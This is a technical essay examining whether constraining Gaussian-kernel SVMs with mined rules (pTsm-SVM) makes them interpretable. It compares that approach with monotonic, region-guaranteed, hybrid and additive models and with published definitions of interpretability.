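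They also choose the strength of the constraints in an unusual way. In an exact solution, training computes a multiplier βⱼ for each constraint, which measures how strongly that constraint affects the result. Chen and colleagues instead try values between 0 and 1/N and select among them by five-fold cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on four fifths of the data and tests on the rest. This increases the average processing time for the liver data from 4.7 to 116.6 seconds. It also selects the strength that predicts best, whether or not the SVM then follows the rules. If values near zero predict best, the rules will have little effect. In their cancer test, by contrast, Mangasarian and Wild set the penalty for breaking a rule at one million so that the SVM would follow the rules very strictly.

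### The gap in Proposition 4

Chen and colleagues wanted to train pTsm-SVM with LIBSVM, which does not accept additional constraints. They therefore rewrote the problem. In Proposition 4 of the preprint they multiply each rule constraint by the αⱼ of the training example it concerns. For a positive rule this gives

αⱼ [f(xⱼ) − m + v·g(xⱼ) + ζⱼ] ≥ 0

The new problem is a relaxation of the old one, although the preprint states that the two are equivalent because αⱼ is never negative. Multiplying an inequality by a positive number gives an equivalent inequality, but αⱼ is zero for every training example that is not a support vector. The constraint then becomes 0 ≥ 0, which is true whatever the score is. The new constraints therefore allow every solution that the old ones allow, but also others that break the rule without a penalty. A later remark in the preprint has the same flaw, because it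 gives λ₊/αⱼ as the upper limit for a multiplier, which is undefined when αⱼ = 0.

In the new problem, the solution can include αⱼ = 0 just because this removes the penalty, so αⱼ = 0 does not guarantee that the rule holds for that example. In an ordinary SVM, αⱼ = 0 means that the example is safely on the correct side, so a rule with m = 0 holds there.

When m = 1, the two problems can have different solutions. The αs add up to at most 1 and a Gaussian kernel never exceeds 1, so the scores of any two inputs differ by less than 1. A positive and a negative rule together require scores of at least 1 and at most −1, which differ by at least 2, so the old problem includes a penalty for every choice of the αs. In the new problem, the penalty disappears if αⱼ = 0 for every example the rules cover, provided that the remaining αs can still add up to ν. If λ₊ and λ₋ are large, the new problem therefore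 has a lower minimum.

The rewriting can reverse the effect of a rule. Suppose a covered positive example scores below m by an amount s. In the old problem, increasing αⱼ raises the positive bump at xⱼ, which reduces the penalty. In the new problem, the penalty for a fixed multiplier βⱼ is βⱼ αⱼ s, and increasing αⱼ by a small amount ε changes it by about βⱼ(s − αⱼ)ε. For the liver data αⱼ is at most about 0.004, so the penalty falls as αⱼ gets smaller, unless the example almost satisfies the rule. Other things being equal, an example that breaks the rule therefore loses influence on the SVM, whereas Chen and colleagues wanted the covered examples to have more influence.

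For these reasons, a trained pTsm-SVM may not follow its rules even for the 13 men on whom training imposed them. Checking this would require computing their scores. Rewriting the old problem is also unnecessary, since it is already a quadratic program with linear constraints, which general-purpose software can solve. The abstract of the journal version, *Incorporation of Data-Mined Knowledge into Black-Box SVM for Interpretability*, describes the reformulated problem as "standard quadratic programming", so this criticism applies to the preprint.

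### Ranked weights and monotonicity

People can also give an SVM information that does not assign a region to a class. Small, Wallace and colleagues (2011), in *The Constrained Weight Space SVM*, let experts rank features. In classifying film reviews, for example, an expert might say that "terrific" is a more positive word than "lively", followed by "muddy" and then "terrible". Each neighbouring pair gives a constraint on the weights of a linear SVM, such as

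w(terrific) − w(lively) ≥ ρ

Training favors a large ρ, and upper and lower limits on the weights keep ρ from growing forever. The paper's formulation does not require ρ to be positive, so strong evidence in the data can still reverse the expert's ordering.

Small and colleagues wanted to reduce the number of examples that experts have to label. In one of their applications, doctors look for the few relevant papers among thousands of abstracts, and it is quicker to say that "rats" suggests an irrelevant paper than to label hundreds of abstracts. A reader can easily check whether the finished SVM respects the ranking by comparing its weights. This works only because the SVM is linear, since a Gaussian-kernel SVM has no such weights. But a linear SVM would have been readable even without the ranking.

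A monotonicity constraint, which makes sense for both kinds of SVM, requires that raising a certain input never lowers the score. For example, a bank might require that a higher income never counts against an applicant, other things being equal. These constraints, too, can come from experts or be mined from data. The survey *Monotonic classification* (2018) describes an SVM for credit ratings that uses constraints from financial experts, and another that takes its constraints from the ordering of the training data.

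A linear SVM needs only the constraint wⱼ ≥ 0 to be monotonic in feature j everywhere. With a Gaussian kernel, the slope ∂f/∂xⱼ must be at least zero at every input, which gives infinitely many constraints. *Monotonic Calibrated Interpolated Look-Up Tables* (2015) reports that Lauer and Bloch constrained the slope only at the training examples, which makes an SVM more monotonic but doesn't guarantee monotonicity elsewhere.

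A Gaussian-kernel SVM cannot be monotonic in a feature over an unlimited range unless the feature has no effect. The score approaches −γ as xⱼ increases or decreases without limit, and a score that never falls can do this only if it is constant. The constraint therefore has to be limited to a range, such as incomes between zero and a million.

If an SVM were monotonic in one blood test within such a range, a doctor would know for every patient in the range which way a change in that test could move the score, though not by how much. This could help a reader in a way that the mined rules do not, since the positive liver rule covers only a few of the men.

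### Guarantees over a whole region

Aubin-Frankowski and Szabó (2020), in *Hard Shape-Constrained Kernel Machines*, found a way to guarantee a constraint at every point of a region by checking finitely many points. They add a safety buffer. Choose points xₘ so that every point of the region lies within a distance δ of at least one of them. Between a chosen point and its neighbours, the score of a kernel machine can change by at most η‖w‖, where η depends on the kernel and on δ. To guarantee a score of at least 1 throughout the region, it is therefore enough to require

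f(xₘ) ≥ 1 + η‖w‖

at each of the chosen points. Without the buffer this would be an ordinary mesh. The same method works for slopes, so it can guarantee monotonicity as well.

For the Gaussian kernel, η = √(2 − 2exp(−δ²/σ²)). If δ is a tenth of σ, the buffer is 0.14‖w‖, and if δ is half of σ, it is 0.67‖w‖. A smaller buffer excludes fewer classifiers that would have obeyed the rule, but it requires more points. The liver data have six features, scaled to run from 0 to 1. With σ = 1, a regular grid that covers all possible inputs needs 729 points for the 0.67‖w‖ buffer and about 4.8 million for the 0.14‖w‖ buffer. The solver's work per step can grow with the cube of the number of points. Aubin-Frankowski and Szabó tested data sets with one to three features, where fewer than 100 extra points were enough.

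Aubin-Frankowski and Szabó worked on regression, which predicts a number, but the guarantee does not depend on how training errors are measured, so it would also hold for an SVM. It applies only inside the chosen region. In one of their examples, curves constrained not to cross within the range of the data do cross outside it. Two contradictory rules, like those for the liver data, would leave the problem without a solution, so the contradiction would be discovered before anybody relied on the rules. Aubin-Frankowski and Szabó write that such constraints "help interpretability", but do not test this with readers.

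Researchers are still working on guarantees that cover a whole region. Jensen (2026), in *Positive, monotone, and convex Gaussian process regression with Laplacian eigenfunctions*, guarantees that a curve is positive, rising or convex throughout an interval. To make a curve positive, he separates out its constant term and requires it to be at least as large as the deepest dip below zero in the rest of the curve. This is exact and needs no buffer, but it handles only one input, and finding the deepest dip would be harder with six. The constant −γ in an SVM could be used in the same way. Lowering γ far enough makes the score positive throughout any bounded region, but it also moves many other inputs into the positive class. For two inputs, *A conic optimization framework for shape-constrained functional regression analysis* (2026) describes a method that imposes constraints along a finite set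 of curves on a surface but does not guarantee them between those curves.

*POLICE* (2022) offers a different kind of guarantee for some neural networks. It forces a network to be exactly linear, apart from a constant, within a chosen region with flat sides, and *mPOLICE* (2025) extends this to several separate regions. A linear score takes its lowest value at a corner of such a region, so checking the corners establishes the class everywhere inside. A short list of weights would also describe the network exactly within the region, which comes closer to partial interpretability than a penalty at 13 training examples does. But the method works only for networks built from linear pieces, and the score of a Gaussian-kernel SVM is not exactly linear on any region unless it is constant everywhere.

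## What the constraint changes in the trained classifier

pTsm-SVM checks its rules at only a few points and lets training break them for a penalty. Chen and colleagues nonetheless have an argument for interpretability that does not depend on strict enforcement. They hold that the rules change the SVM's structure and the algorithm that solves it, and that this makes the SVM partly readable.

### The structural argument

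An ordinary SVM is trained only for a wide margin with few errors, an aim unrelated to livers or blood tests. Training pTsm-SVM adds aims that a doctor can read, such as giving a positive score to men whose MCV is low relative to their AST. Users who care more about understanding the model can shift weight from the "black" part of the objective to the "white" part.

If a doctor asks why the SVM classifies one of these men as positive, part of the answer is that training penalised any other classification. The rule used in training is one of the causes of the SVM's behaviour, and people usually want an explanation to identify causes. Rule extraction cannot provide this kind of explanation, because an extracted rule had no influence on the SVM.

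Chen and colleagues also cite a ranking by Hu and colleagues of three ways to put knowledge into a neural network. Building it into the network's structure adds the most transparency, putting it into the training algorithm adds less, and putting it into the data adds the least. If something similar holds for SVMs, the argument depends on which of the three a rule changes.

### The score keeps its form

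After training, pTsm-SVM classifies a new patient by the same kernel sum as an ordinary Gaussian-kernel SVM, f(x) = Σ αᵢ yᵢ k(x, xᵢ) + b. The rules do not appear in this sum, so the SVM does not check whether a patient satisfies them. The rules can only have influenced the values of the αs and b.

The rules also leave the limits on the αs unchanged, including the requirement that the αs of the positive and negative examples have equal sums. Because the additional constraints have slack, they penalize some sets of αs but exclude none, although Chen and colleagues suggest that they greatly reduce the range of possible solutions. Someone given only a trained SVM's support vectors, αs and b could not tell whether its designers had used any rules.

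These limits also set a minimum number of terms in the sum. If no α exceeds 1/N and together they add up to at least ν, at least νN of them are above zero. Chen and colleagues try values of ν from 0.1 upwards, so an SVM trained on 241 liver records has at least 25 support vectors. When ν is about 0.84, near the top of their range, it has more than 200. To work out a patient's score, a doctor must compare the patient with every support vector on all six features, however short the rules are.

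Chen and colleagues use the word "structure" in two ways. When they discuss interpretability, they say the rules have changed the structure of the SVM. But when they explain why LIBSVM can train pTsm-SVM, they write that the problem has "the same structure" as that of a pure black-box SVM. Both statements can be true if the first is about the terms in the training objective and the second is about their general mathematical form. Neither describes a change in how the trained SVM reaches a decision.

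Dropping the margin term and keeping only the penalties for breaking rules would not make the model a white box either. Training could then produce any SVM that satisfies the rules at the examples they cover, regardless of how it classified the other 90% or so of the men. This SVM would be even harder to predict than an ordinary one.

### Rules at labelled points act as weights

The effect of a rule on the coefficients is easy to derive if training imposes it only at examples that already have the right label. Let g(x) ≤ 0 be the condition of a positive rule. Its constraint at a covered example xⱼ is

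f(xⱼ) − m + v·g(xⱼ) + ζⱼ ≥ 0, with ζⱼ ≥ 0

Since g(xⱼ) is zero or negative, it equals −|g(xⱼ)|. Training makes the slack as small as the constraint allows, which gives

ζⱼ = max(0, m + v·|g(xⱼ)| − f(xⱼ))

An ordinary SVM already charges a positive example C·max(0, 1 − f(xⱼ)) for falling short of the margin. If one adds the rule's penalty to such an SVM, the total charge for a covered example is

C·max(0, 1 − f(xⱼ)) + λ₊·max(0, m + v·|g(xⱼ)| − f(xⱼ))

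With v = 0 and m = 1, the two parts combine into (C + λ₊)·max(0, 1 − f(xⱼ)), so the rule only increases the example's weight. If C = 1 and λ₊ = 2, each covered man counts three times, and adding two more copies of his record to the training data would produce the same SVM without the rule. With m = 0, the extra penalty applies only if the SVM misclassifies him.

A positive v would give each covered example its own margin. For the man with an MCV of 87 and an AST of 55, the left side of the positive liver rule is about −0.15, so with v = 2 and m = 1 he would need a score of 1.3 to avoid the penalty. A man exactly on the rule's edge would need only 1. The rule's formula could affect training at these points only through a positive v, but training sets v to zero if v is a free variable.

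pTsm-SVM differs from this weighted SVM in one respect. Three copies of a record could together have three times the usual maximum coefficient, but pTsm-SVM keeps the limit of 1/N for every example. The rules can therefore give the 13 covered men no more influence than any other man in the data could have.

The additional weight has no effect if the ordinary SVM already gives all 13 men a score of at least 1, because the new penalty is then zero and the old solution remains optimal. If the weight does have an effect, the boundary moves near some of these men. On Hu and colleagues' scale, adding this weight would count as putting knowledge into the data, the least transparent of the three ways.

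### The blast-furnace rules as costs

In their 2023 paper on blast furnaces, Chen and colleagues explicitly weight classification errors. They train one SVM to recognise low silicon readings and another to separate high readings from normal ones. For the first SVM, misclassifying a reading that is not low has a weight of 1, and misclassifying a low reading has a weight of 2. If the reading before a low one was also low, the weight is 2ĉ, where ĉ is a whole number from 1 to 5 chosen by cross-validation.

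The training problem is the same as for an ordinary SVM, except that the upper limits on the αs are proportional to these costs. An important example can thus have up to ten times the coefficient of a reading that is not low. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the model adds little in theory to earlier SVMs with unequal costs, and see their main contribution as obtaining the experts' knowledge.

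An operator who knows the costs can expect more warnings after a low reading. If p is the chance that the next reading is low, a classifier that minimises the expected cost after a low reading should predict "low" when 2ĉ·p > 1 − p, or p > 1/(1 + 2ĉ). This threshold is 33% with ĉ = 1 and 9% with ĉ = 5. But the operator still cannot tell whether the SVM will give a warning for a particular set of temperatures and pressures, because he does not know what chance of a low reading it effectively assigns to them.

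Reading the rule as a prediction that "low follows low" would be misleading, because the prediction would be wrong more often than right. In the training samples that Chen and colleagues plot, a low reading followed another low reading 41% of the time at one furnace and 49% at the other.

Chen and colleagues call this SVM a "partially transparent black-box model" and write that its outputs "still cannot be accurately predicted". They are more cautious here than about pTsm-SVM, although both methods work by making certain training examples more important.

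### Rules that fail between the checked points

A classifier that satisfies a rule at every checked point may still break it for most of the inputs the rule covers. One example is an SVM with a single feature x and the rule "if x is between 0 and 4, then positive". Its kernel is exp(−d²/σ²), where d is the distance between two inputs and σ = 0.5. It has positive support vectors at x = 0, 2 and 4, each with a coefficient of 1, and an offset of −0.5. The negative examples that balance these coefficients are too far away to affect the scores between 0 and 4.

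At each of the three support vectors, that point contributes 1 to the kernel sum and the others contribute almost nothing, so the score is about 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The rule therefore holds comfortably at these points. But at x = 1, the two nearest support vectors contribute only exp(−4) ≈ 0.018 each, so the score is 2 × 0.018 − 0.5 ≈ −0.46 and the SVM classifies the input as negative. The score is positive only within about 0.42 of a support vector, so the SVM breaks the rule on 58% of the interval.

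Two more support vectors at x = 1 and x = 3, also with coefficients of 1, would close the gaps. The lowest score in the interval would then be about 0.24. The kernel's width determines how close together the points must be.

Chen and colleagues search for σ between 0.125 and 64, with features that range from 0 to 1. At σ = 0.125, the similarity of two inputs falls to 0.02 when they are only 0.25 apart, so gaps like those in the example could well occur. At σ = 64, even opposite corners of the six-feature space have a similarity above 0.998, and the SVM behaves almost like a linear one. A linear score that satisfies a rule at two points also satisfies it everywhere between them. So the constraint is most trustworthy when the kernel is so wide that a linear SVM, whose weights anyone can read, would give nearly the same results.

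### What a guaranteed rule would tell a reader

If a safety buffer like the one Aubin-Frankowski and Szabó used had guaranteed the positive liver rule throughout the rule's region, a doctor could state the class of every man it covers without computing any kernel values. She would also know that the other four measurements could not change that class. For the man with an MCV of 87 and an AST of 55, the prediction would stay positive whatever his GGT or drinking. It would also stay positive if his MCV were higher, as long as it was below about 96, where the rule stops applying.

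This would improve the doctor's understanding of the SVM, even though the score would still be a long sum, because she would have a true statement about the SVM that she could use without looking inside it.

The statement describes the SVM only for the 5.5% of men the rule covers. Guaranteeing the negative rule as well would raise coverage to 9.6%, but that would first require removing the contradiction between the two rules, for instance by applying the negative rule only where the positive one does not apply.

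Even 9.6% overstates how much the rules would help a doctor predict the SVM. Most of the records are positive, so a doctor who knew nothing about the SVM might guess "positive" for everyone. The positive rule would make her certain about 19 men but would not change any of her guesses. The negative rule would change 14 guesses, or 4%.

### Letting the rules make the decision

Another way to get a guarantee is to replace the SVM's decision with a rule's wherever a rule applies. *Hybrid Predictive Model* (Wang and Lin, 2019) does this by combining two sets of short rules with an existing black box. If an input satisfies any positive rule, it is classified as positive. Otherwise, if it satisfies any negative rule, it is classified as negative. The black box classifies only the inputs that no rule covers. Because the positive rules are applied first, an input that satisfies rules of both kinds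 is always classified as positive.

Combining the two liver rules with an ordinary SVM in such a hybrid would not require retraining the SVM, checking a mesh of points or choosing a penalty. The hybrid would follow both rules exactly, in the stated order, for every possible patient. It would also make no new errors on the 345 records, since the rules match the labels of all 33 men they cover. This is a simpler and more reliable way to make a classifier follow readable rules than pTsm-SVM.

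Wang and Lin define a hybrid's transparency as the share of the data that its readable part processes. *Gaining Free or Low-Cost Transparency with Interpretable Partial Substitute* (2018) uses the same definition, under which a black box has a transparency of 0 and a fully interpretable model has 1. The liver hybrid would have a transparency of 9.6%, and pTsm-SVM on its own has 0 because the kernel sum decides every case.

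On other data, rules can decide a much larger share of cases. Wang and Lin search for rules that are short and accurate and that cover as many cases as possible. To predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, they combined two rules with AdaBoost, a method that adds up many small classifiers. One rule predicts a lower income for people aged 41 or under who have no capital gains, work less than 40 hours a week and are not married. On test data, the two rules decided 71.6% of cases, and the hybrid was right 85.0% of the time, compared with 85.6% for AdaBoost alone. On data from a survey of young people's exposure to violence, two rules decided 80.0% of cases when predicting delinquency. That hybrid was right 90.6% of the time, slightly more often than its black box alone, at 90.4%.

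The income result is less impressive compared with Wang and Lin's own baselines. A decision tree with fewer than 30 endpoints was also right 85.0% of the time, and people can follow a tree that small for every case. The hybrid's advantage is that two rules are quicker to read. On two other data sets, about shopping coupons and police searches, the hybrids lost accuracy steadily as transparency increased.

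The rules in a hybrid can also be linear inequalities. Wang and Lin's second design computes a weighted sum of a few features and compares it with two thresholds. The hybrid classifies a case as positive if the sum is above the upper threshold and negative if it is below the lower one, and the black box handles the cases in between. In one such hybrid for the income data, the linear rule decided 39.0% of cases, and the hybrid's overall accuracy was 86.1%.

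Ferry, Laberge and Aïvodji (2023), in *Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models*, define transparency more formally as C = P(x ∈ Ω), where Ω is the region in which the simple model decides. In practice, one estimates C by counting the cases that fall in Ω, so it depends on who the patients are. They also point out that two hybrids can give the same answer for every input and still have different regions. If an ordinary SVM already obeyed the liver rules, putting the rules in front of it would raise transparency from 0 to 9.6% without changing any predictions. Transparency in this sense depends on how a model reaches its answers, and changing the answers is neither necessary nor sufficient to increase it.

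Ferry and colleagues also train hybrids in the opposite order. They train the rules first, then reweight the training examples so that the black box specialises in the cases the rules don't cover. pTsm-SVM instead puts extra weight on the examples its rules cover, where a reader of the rules needs the black box least.

A single transparency figure may not show which groups receive readable decisions. *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed* (2026) reports that hybrids often give some demographic groups readable decisions while sending a larger share of other groups to the black box. The differences were substantial across four training methods and three data sets when both parts of the hybrid were in active use. Limiting the difference during training reduced it considerably, with little loss of accuracy.

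Recent research uses the term "partially interpretable" for this kind of model. In *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees* (2026), a simple model either predicts or defers to a black box, and the choice to defer is also readable, so users always know which of the two produced their answer. *Multistage Defer Trees for Hybrid Interpretability* (2026) likewise reserves the black box for parts of the data where no simple model is accurate enough. pTsm-SVM, by contrast, has no distinct interpretable part in either the input space or the score.

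### SVMs that add up small functions

An SVM can also be readable for every input if its designers restrict the shape of the score. Van Belle and Lisboa, in *White box radial basis function classifiers with component selection*, replace the Gaussian kernel with an average of smaller ones, each of which compares two inputs on only two features:

K(x, z) = 2/(d(d − 1)) · Σ exp(−[(xₚ − zₚ)² + (x_q − z_q)²]/σ²)

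Here d is the number of features, and the sum runs over all pairs p and q. Putting this kernel into the SVM's score and changing the order of the two sums gives

f(x) = Σ fₚq(xₚ, x_q) + b

Each function fₚq still contains a sum over all support vectors, but its value depends on just two numbers, so one can compute it once for every combination and print it as a coloured map. A doctor finds the patient's place on each map and adds up the values without having to look at the support vectors.

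Six features would still give 15 maps. Van Belle and Lisboa therefore split the functions into one-feature curves and two-feature interactions, and a second training step keeps only the useful ones. On data about diabetes among Pima women in the United States, this usually left three curves, for glucose, body mass index and age. The average AUC (area under the ROC curve) was 0.826, the same as for an ordinary Gaussian-kernel SVM. On breast cancer data it was 0.990, compared with 0.996 for the ordinary SVM.

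The curves can show things that a list of rules would miss. In the diabetes model, the score rises with body mass index (BMI) up to a BMI of about 30 and then changes little, and the contribution of age falls after 50. If the model contains only one-feature curves, a given rise in glucose changes the score by the same amount for every patient who starts from the same glucose level, unlike in an ordinary Gaussian-kernel SVM.

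Rules are also much easier to check in such a model, because a reader only has to add up values from a few plots. Suppose the glucose curve never falls below 1.5 for values above 160, the body mass index curve never falls below 0.2 for values above 30, the age curve never falls below −0.8, and the offset is −0.5. Every woman with a glucose value above 160 and a body mass index above 30 then has a score of at least 1.5 + 0.2 − 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.4. This proves that the rule holds throughout its region, including the parts without any data.

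The selected features can vary with how the data are split. On the breast cancer data, the method chose the same two features in seven of ten random splits. Van Belle and Lisboa suggest that when the selections differ, doctors should discuss the alternatives and choose the model that makes the most clinical sense, which requires models they can read. The method also becomes slow with many features, and Van Belle and Lisboa recommend it for at most 20.

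*The partial response SVM* (Walters, Ortega-Martorell and colleagues) starts from an ordinary Gaussian-kernel SVM and converts its score into log-odds, a scale on which contributions add up. The method then varies one feature at a time, with the others held at their medians, and records how the log-odds change, which gives a curve for each feature. Varying two features together and subtracting their separate curves gives the interactions. A logistic regression takes the curves and interactions as inputs and makes the predictions, with a penalty that removes unnecessary terms.

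On the diabetes data, the new model kept 7 of the 28 possible functions and had an AUC of 0.806, compared with 0.801 for the original SVM. On the German credit data, it kept 18 of 21 and had an AUC of 0.754, compared with 0.757. The credit model is less interpretable, because a loan officer would have to combine up to 18 plots to understand a decision based on six features. Its transparency would be 1 by the hybrid definition, but Wang and Lin themselves describe a linear model with 303 weights as practically a black box.

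The new model classifies with the plotted functions themselves, so the plots describe it exactly. They describe the original SVM only approximately, since they leave out interactions among three or more features. One test in *Partial Responses* (Walters, 2025), a thesis that develops the method further, uses artificial data whose classes depend on three features jointly. The original SVM had an AUC of 0.9998 and the readable model 0.9978. Adding a term for everything the plots omit raised the readable model's AUC to 0.9997, but that term cannot be plotted as a simple curve or map. Walters warns that an earlier method, which approximates an existing SVM by its one- and two-feature parts, becomes invalid when the omitted part is too large to ignore.

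A plot can also describe a model exactly and still mislead readers about the disease. In Walters's diabetes model, the curves for glucose and body mass index rise slightly at very low values as well as at high ones. The rise at low values could reflect a real danger, but Walters notes that it could also be an artefact of the rounded boundaries that a Gaussian kernel produces where there are few data. He prints a histogram of the patients' values below each curve so that readers can see where this is the case.

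## What "more interpretable" could mean

Chen and colleagues formally define "prior information" but do not define interpretability, so their claim is hard to confirm or refute. This omission is common. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that many papers call a model interpretable without explaining what they mean, and he asked researchers to fix a specific definition when making such claims. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still calls interpretability an ill-defined concept.

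An SVM with added rules does better on some of the several more precise definitions of interpretability than on others. Since the claim is that rules make an SVM *more* interpretable, a property that the baseline SVM already has cannot support it. Accuracy alone cannot support it either because, as Lipton points out, people who ask for an interpretation as well as a test accuracy must want something that accuracy does not measure.

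### Following the calculation

Lipton calls a model simulatable if a person can work through every step of its calculation, from input to prediction, in a reasonable time. "Reasonable" is subjective, but he thinks human capacities are limited enough that people could disagree about it only by a few orders of magnitude.

For the liver data, comparing one patient with one support vector takes 20 operations: six subtractions, six squarings, five additions, a division, an exponential and a multiplication. The smallest SVM that Chen and colleagues' settings allow has 25 support vectors, so it needs about 525 operations per patient. One with 200 support vectors needs about 4,200. Adding rules does not shorten the calculation. Someone with a calculator could finish the smaller one in an hour or two, but would still not know how the SVM will classify the next patient.

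In *Interpretable machine learning*, Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019) give an example of a model that people can simulate, a list of seven if-then statements that predicts stroke risk for patients with an irregular heartbeat. The first line gives a risk of 58.9% to patients over 60 who are paralysed on one side, and the last line covers everyone the earlier lines missed. The two liver rules look like the start of such a list, but its last line would require calculating the kernel sum for 90% of the men.

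Lipton's second notion, decomposability, requires an intuitive explanation for each input, parameter and step of the calculation. In an ordinary SVM, an α of zero marks an example safely on the correct side, but the αs in the preprint's version of pTsm-SVM lack even this simple meaning. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) describes a survey that measured decomposability by asking people how a formula behaves when one variable moves within an interval. For a Gaussian-kernel SVM, the answer generally depends on all the other features, with or without rules.

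The inputs themselves must also mean something to the reader, and one of Chen and colleagues' data sets fails this condition badly. Both mined rules for Breast cancer use x₁. The original data describe each tissue sample by nine cell measurements. LIBSVM's file has ten features because it keeps the sample's ID number as the first. The positive rule is

0.8855·x₁ − 0.4646·x₉ + 0.2890 ≤ 0

so two samples with identical cells can fall on different sides of it because of their ID numbers. The rule is short, but no pathologist could explain its first term.

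A training algorithm has what Lipton calls algorithmic transparency if, for example, one can prove that it will reach a unique solution even on new data. Ordinary SVM training does well by this standard because its objective is convex, or bowl-shaped, so training can't get stuck in a false minimum. Adding slack penalties keeps the objective convex, so it preserves this transparency but doesn't increase it.

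The rewritten problem in Chen and colleagues' preprint may lose this advantage. It multiplies αⱼ by the score at xⱼ, which itself contains the αs. Take two positive examples with a similarity of r, and suppose a rule covers only the first, with a fixed multiplier β. The quadratic part of the objective is

½[(1 − 2β)α₁² + 2r(1 − β)α₁α₂ + α₂²]

which is convex only if 1 − 2β ≥ r²(1 − β)². The condition fails when r is extremely close to 1, as it is for similar patients under a very wide kernel. Training may then settle on a solution that is not the best one.

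*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* uses the same term differently, for models whose mathematical path from input to output can be inspected. Every SVM with published support vectors and αs meets this definition, so the definition does not distinguish pTsm-SVM from the baseline.

### What the rules tell a reader

Murdoch and colleagues start from what people want to learn. They define interpretable machine learning as the use of models to extract relevant knowledge about relationships in data, and they set three standards for it:

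- Predictive accuracy is how well the model captures the real relationships. An average is often not enough, since errors may be concentrated in one class.
- Descriptive accuracy is how well an interpretation captures what the model has learned.
- Relevancy is whether the interpretation gives a particular audience insight into its problem.

This framework gives some reason to report accuracy and interpretability together, as Chen and colleagues do. Even a perfect description of a poor model reveals little about the world, so an interpretation becomes more valuable as the model improves, but only if it describes the model accurately.

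Here the interpretation is the list of rules, and its descriptive accuracy depends on how often the SVM gives covered inputs the class that the rule implies. Chen and colleagues do not report this rate, which would also need to be compared with an ordinary SVM's. Suppose pTsm-SVM agrees with the liver rule on 99% of covered inputs. Training has made the SVM easier to describe if an ordinary SVM agrees on only 90%, but not if it also agrees on 99%.

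A rule that matches a classifier's output for every patient in a test may not use the same variables as the classifier. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, discusses COMPAS, a proprietary program that US courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica approximated it with a linear model and concluded that it depended on race. Rudin objects that race is correlated with age and criminal history, so an approximation may use race even if COMPAS does not. Similarly, a liver rule could match the SVM's output for every covered patient while the SVM relied on other blood tests that vary with MCV and AST.

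Murdoch and colleagues' term "modular" is close to "partly interpretable". It describes a model in which people can interpret a meaningful part of the prediction process independently. pTsm-SVM is not modular in this sense, because its "white-box part" plays no separate role in predictions.

Whether the rules are relevant depends on the audience. Chen and colleagues write that for the cancer and heart data, the most important things are to diagnose correctly and "to give the etiology" (the cause of the disease). Mined rules are associations, which may suggest a cause for scientists to test but do not establish one. A doctor who writes an expert rule learns nothing new about the disease from it, but may learn something about the model.

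Stability is a further difficulty. Murdoch and colleagues warn against interpreting any part of a model that changes when the data change slightly. Chen and colleagues ran ten experiments with different random splits but report only one pair of rules for each data set. For the liver data, the second-best pair of features captured only three fewer men than the selected pair, so another random sample could easily have led to a different selection.

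### Which kind of evidence fits the claim

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, define interpretability as the ability to explain or present something to a human in understandable terms. They describe three levels of evaluating it.

The most demanding level uses real people and real tasks. For example, researchers might measure how well foremen control a blast furnace with the help of an SVM. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest comparing a model's explanations with those that human experts give to colleagues.

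The middle level still tests people but gives them a simpler task. In forward simulation, a person sees an explanation and an input and predicts the model's output. The prediction counts as correct if it matches the model's output, even when the model is wrong. In counterfactual simulation, the person says what would have to change for the model to give a different output. A rule could help with either task, but only if it covers the input and the SVM follows it.

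The least expensive level of evaluation involves no human participants. Researchers measure a proxy for interpretability, such as the number of rules or the depth of a decision tree. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the proxy.

Chen and colleagues' evidence belongs to this last level, but nobody has validated their proxy, the presence of rules in training. Doshi-Velez and Kim accept better accuracy as evidence at this level only for a type of model that people have already shown they can interpret. Using pTsm-SVM's accuracy this way would assume what Chen and colleagues want to show. Doshi-Velez and Kim also hold that the evaluation should match the claim. Chen and colleagues' claim is about what helps doctors, lenders and foremen, so it needs evidence from people like them.

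Sanchez and Yu (2026) propose a stricter scheme with five tiers in *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*. Murdoch and colleagues' three standards, which include accuracy, make up only the lowest tier. In the next tier, independent experts judge interpretations without knowing which are genuine. In one study of a heart muscle disease, for example, biologists reviewed gene interactions that an algorithm had found, mixed with lower-ranked and random ones. The higher tiers require stable results that different groups understand in the same way, tests on dozens of data sets, and new experiments that confirm what the interpretation suggested.

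Sanchez and Yu based the scheme on the development of iterative random forests and use the same method to demonstrate it, so the method's good ratings are weak evidence that the tiers are the right ones. The blinded comparison is still useful because it could produce evidence against the claim. If liver specialists found random rules as sensible as the mined rule, their approval of the mined rule would mean very little.

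### Rudin's constraints

The best support for adding rules comes from Rudin, a computer scientist who wants people to stop explaining black boxes and build interpretable models instead. She writes that an interpretable model is usually one whose form its designers have constrained, so that it is useful to someone or obeys structural knowledge of the domain. Her examples include monotonicity, additivity and physical laws. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, turn this into a definition. An interpretable model obeys constraints, specific to its domain, that make the model, its predictions or the data easier for humans to understand. They write the typical training problem as

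minimise (average loss) + C · (interpretability penalty of f), subject to interpretability constraints on f

pTsm-SVM appears to fit this formula, with λ₊ and λ₋ in the role of C. The softness of its penalties is no objection, because the formula includes penalties as well as strict constraints. Rudin and colleagues even allow cross-validation to choose C. Rudin also describes a spectrum from fully transparent models to lightly constrained ones, and at the light end she places models that merely prefer, other things being equal, the variables that experts consider important. A preference for agreeing with a doctor's rule does not seem very different.

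The difference is what a reader learns when the penalty is small. If a penalty on the weights of a linear model drives one weight to zero, anyone can see from the weights that the feature has no effect on any patient's score. A zero penalty for the positive liver rule shows only that 13 men whose labels were already known have high enough scores. This penalty restricts the score at those points, while Rudin's examples restrict the form of the score everywhere. A rule that holds throughout a region, or monotonicity over a stated range, would be a light constraint in her sense, but a soft penalty at a few labelled examples hardly qualifies.

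The definition requires constraints that actually help people, so it is not enough if Chen and colleagues merely intended the rules to make the SVM easier to understand. Rudin and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained with their formula will not necessarily be interpretable enough to use.

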